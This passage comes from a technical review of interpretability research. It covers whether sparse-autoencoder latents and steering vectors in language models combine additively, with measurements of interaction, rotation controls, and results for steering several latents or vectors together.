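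In the earlier example of a neuron that computes ReLU($a+b-1$), the first latent has no effect on its own but adds 1 once the second is present. *MinShap* (2026), which scores how much each latent contributes to a prediction, assumes instead that a latent that adds nothing to a small set of latents will also add nothing to a larger set, on the grounds that SAE latents behave approximately additively. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) calls the way several latents combine or interfere an open challenge.

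### Measuring additivity

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far real latents depart from additivity. For each prompt, they chose one layer and one token and took the 16 latents with the highest values. They then kept some of these latents and removed the rest. If $S$ is the set of latents kept, the edited activation is

$$h(S)=h-\sum_{i\notin S} z_i d_i$$

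where the sum covers only the 16 selected latents. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 latents gives the original activation. The researchers ran the remaining layers on $h(S)$ and recorded one number, $g(S)$, such as the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one.

The next step is to predict $g(S)$ by giving each latent a single effect $\theta_i$ and adding up the effects of the latents kept:

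$$a(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

The SAE additivity residual, or SAR₁, is the share of the variance in $g$ that the best such sum fails to explain:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[g(S)]}$$

Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt. They fitted the effects on 256 of these and measured the error on the other 128.

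Suppose there are only two latents, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either and 3 with both.

| Latents kept | Output | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The outputs have a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 1.1875. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. When all subsets are equally likely, a pair's interaction contributes its square divided by 16 to the variance, or 0.0625 here. This gives an SAR₁ of 0.0625 / 1.1875, or about 0.053. SAR₁ is one third for the ReLU neuron and reaches its maximum of 1 for an output that is 1 when exactly one latent is present and 0 otherwise.

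Testing latents one at a time can give a wrong prediction of their joint effect even when SAR₁ is low. In the table, the best-fitting effect of each latent is 1.5, the average of its effect without the other latent (1) and with it (2). A researcher who tested each latent alone and added the effects would predict an output of 2 for both, but the true value is 3. Removing each latent from the pair and adding the drops would lead to a prediction of 4 for the total drop, which is also 3. Both predictions are off by a third of the true value, although SAR₁ is only about 5 per cent.

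### Results for three models

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, completing sentences about people like Mary and John, and comparing numbers. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so a sum of single effects typically explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the output.

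Some of this success comes from the choice of layer. The main experiments used layers about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each model, where less nonlinear computation remains. SAR₁ fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256.

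When the researchers removed only half of each latent's contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight of nine settings, as expected, because most smooth functions are nearly linear over a short range. Including more latents raised SAR₁, for example from 0.046 with six latents to 0.087 with 20 for comparing numbers in Gemma-3 1B.

The researchers also fitted a new set of effects for every prompt. SAR₁ could be low for two sentences even if a latent raised the score for "are" in one and lowered it in the other. The experiment therefore tests whether effects add within a prompt, but not whether a latent has the same effect in new contexts, which a systematic basis would require.

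### Rotated coordinates

Since a rotated dictionary can fit activations as well as the original, Ma and colleagues asked whether its effects would add equally well. For each prompt, they replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same total. With three contributions $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$, one such replacement is

$$\tfrac13(2\delta_1+2\delta_2-\delta_3),\qquad \tfrac13(2\delta_2+2\delta_3-\delta_1),\qquad \tfrac13(2\delta_3+2\delta_1-\delta_2)$$

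They then kept and removed these mixtures in the same way as the latents, using 100 prompts per setting and eight rotations per prompt. The latents had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 settings, though the size of the gap varied widely between settings.

| Model and task | SAE latents | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 |
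| Gemma, name copying | 0.0410 | 0.0833 |
| Gemma, Mary and John | 0.0213 | 0.0240 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 |

In the last of these settings, the latents did better than the median rotation on only 54 per cent of prompts.

This evidence is useful because it comes from the model's later layers, which SAE training does not take into account. Two dictionaries that reconstruct an activation equally well can differ in how simply they describe its effects, which is a reason to prefer the one that gives the simpler description. But random rotations are a weak comparison, since nobody would propose an arbitrary mixture of 16 latents as a concept. The rotation test did not include an SAE trained from another seed, a Matryoshka SAE or the model's own neurons, any of which might do as well or better. It therefore cannot show that the learned latents are the best units, let alone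 the only correct ones.

Part of the gap could also arise because the rotated mixtures produce unusual activations. Keeping only the first mixture above gives $\delta_3$ a strength of −⅓, and keeping the first two gives $\delta_2$ a strength of 4⁄3. SAE values are never negative, so some of the rotated activations don't correspond to any SAE code. The average squared size of the change is the same for latents and rotations, but later layers may respond less regularly to these unusual activations.

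Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to additivity in a separate comparison of six SAEs on one layer of Gemma-3 1B. The researchers predicted the effect of removing several latents by adding up the effects of removing each one alone. They measured how often this sum was wrong about whether the output would rise or fall, and how far the combination with the best predicted effect fell short of the true best. Reconstruction error had correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 with these mistakes, compared with 0.20 to 0.43 for SAR₁. However, SAR₁ has an advantage because it is a measure of prediction error.

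### Adding pairs

The sum of single effects can be extended with a term for each pair of latents:

$$a(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i+\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}}\theta_{ij}$$

These terms describe the model's output and leave the reconstruction unchanged, unlike the product terms in PolySAE's decoder. In the two-latent example, an effect of 1 for each latent and another of 1 for the pair reproduce all four outputs exactly.

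Ma and colleagues measured how well each model ranked unseen combinations by their outputs, using a rank correlation they call rank fidelity. Adding pair terms raised average rank fidelity from 0.9782 to 0.9959 and improved it in all 18 settings. The shortfall from choosing the wrong combination as best fell from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent of the output range. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse rankings in every setting, so the gains did not come merely from having more coefficients.

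Most of what the single effects missed therefore seems to come from interactions between pairs, at least for these latents. But the researchers fitted all 137 coefficients of the pairwise model to measurements from the same prompt. The model summarises many experiments on that prompt, and nobody could have derived it from the latents' labels.

### Steering with several latents

Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues used latents for steering. They took 16 latents that earlier work had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Each latent belonged to a different layer and had a fixed strength. They tried 1,024 combinations and recorded the model's accuracy with each on 1,400 questions.

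| Prediction | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Even with pairs, more than a third of the variance remained unexplained. The results varied by subject. Single effects left 22 per cent of the variance unexplained for engineering but 92 per cent for chemistry. In five of the 14 subjects, including law and physics, adding pairs increased the error on unseen combinations.

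There are several possible explanations for the difference from the earlier results. Steering adds directions whether or not their latents are active in the text, and a latent in layer 20 acts on an activation that the latents in earlier layers have already changed. The steering experiment also measures a different output, accuracy, which counts each answer as right or wrong, so a small change in the model's scores can have no effect or can flip the answer. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it shows that a low SAR₁ for latents already active in a text does little to predict the effects of combined steering.

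Latents can also cause damage together that none of them causes alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found this with three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, whose labels concerned philosophy of mind, the model's disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. The latents' directions were close to orthogonal, with a highest cosine similarity of 0.24. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Subtracting all three at that strength sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but replaced its content with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs across six prompts.

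Subtracting three directions changes the activation more than subtracting one, so the comparison should account for the size of the change. When the changes were about the same size, random directions produced the codes in 6 of 2,400 outputs, and the philosophy latent alone produced them in 1 of 90. Five other sets of three latents never produced the codes in 360 outputs, though they often damaged the text in other ways. The three latents clearly differ from random directions, but their confidence interval overlaps slightly with that of the philosophy latent alone. In Gemma-2-2B, amplifying three nearly orthogonal latents together made 58 per cent of outputs on ordinary tasks break down. No outputs broke down when one latent was amplified at the same strength, and under 2 per cent did with random directions of matching size.

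### Countries and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, where they combined groups of latents instead of single ones. For each prompt, they took Gemma 2 2B's five most active latents on every token, linked latents in neighbouring layers whose values rose and fell together, and discarded latents that are active in many contexts. They treated the remaining connected groups as candidate modules for a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital of".

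To test a module, the researchers set the latents for the concept in the prompt to zero and amplified those for another concept. They did the same for relations, and for both at once. For example, they asked the model for China's currency, suppressed the modules for China and currency, and amplified those for Nigeria and capital. The model then gave "Abuja" a probability of 70 per cent. The table shows how often each kind of change produced the intended answer. The last column is the product of the two single success rates, which is the joint rate expected if the two changes succeeded independently.

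| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

For country facts, the two changes seem to combine with almost no interference. Translation did somewhat worse than the product, and verb transformation was unreliable even with one change. The synonym, antonym and past-tense relations almost never worked. In one failure, the researchers tried to steer the model from the antonym of "break" to the capitalised form of "include", and it answered "Exclude", the capitalised antonym of "include". An earlier version, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, focused on country relations, where composition works best.

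The groups worked better than single latents. When the researchers used only the most influential latent for each country and relation, the success rate for changing both fell from 90 to 75 per cent. This suggests that the useful unit can be a group of latents spread across layers.

But the researchers selected the final modules by hand, using different rules for different tasks. For country facts, they chose the modules whose removal changed the model's predictions in the most compositional way, which makes successful composition more likely. The test also measures only whether the model gives the right answer, which it can do even if the effects on the model's scores are far from additive. Country facts may be an unusually favourable case, because each combination of country and relation has a definite answer, unlike a request for a synonym.

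### Adding steering vectors

Researchers also steer models without an SAE, using vectors they compute by subtracting the average activation for texts that lack a trait from the average for texts that have it. They have run more experiments on whether the effects of these vectors add up than on whether the effects of latents do.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer and less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts). The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the answer that showed each trait. The last row adds the two separate changes to the unsteered model's percentages.

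| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both vectors added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Sum of separate effects | 45.5 | 31.0 |

The low warmth score is almost exactly what adding the separate effects predicts, although Ogasawara and colleagues describe it as interference between the traits. The vector for sycophancy also changes warmth, so even perfectly additive effects would not let a user control the two traits separately. When the researchers gave each trait its own coordinate, warmth rose to 42 or 43 per cent, still well below its unsteered level. For pairs of strongly correlated traits, a related method almost halved the influence of one trait's setting on the other's score.

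Vectors that are nearly orthogonal should avoid this problem, and Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that simply adding them can work. They steered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, adding each vector at the layer and strength that suited it. One vector controlled the language of the answer and another made the answer shorter. Combinations became less reliable as the cosine similarity between the vectors rose, which happened for language and conciseness in later layers.

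In a larger test, nearly orthogonal vectors still combined poorly. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions in nine models, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it stayed relevant and matched both the target language and the target behaviour. Adding vectors of constant strength averaged 49.6, compared with 72.4 for asking in the prompt. Unlike Kang and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues added the vectors at every layer, which gives the language and behaviour vectors more opportunities to interact. *ORBIT* (2026), which rotates activations instead of adding vectors to them, scored 48.2 in the same test.

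Adding the vectors also damaged the models' general knowledge. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four standard tests was 70.7 per cent without steering, 62.3 per cent with one vector and 41.6 per cent with two. If the losses added up, two vectors would lower accuracy by about 17 percentage points, but they lowered it by 29. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of vectors.

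Gurgurov and colleagues got better results by keeping the directions fixed and training a small function, called a gate, to set each vector's strength from the current activation. Gates trained separately raised the score from 49.6 to 64.8, and gates trained together raised it to 82.5. Accuracy on the knowledge tests recovered to 63.9 per cent. In Llama-3.1 8B, training the gates together reduced how often they pushed in the same direction from 71 to 39 per cent of cases. A strength that suited one vector alone was therefore often wrong for the pair, and the researchers had to retrain the gates for each new combination.
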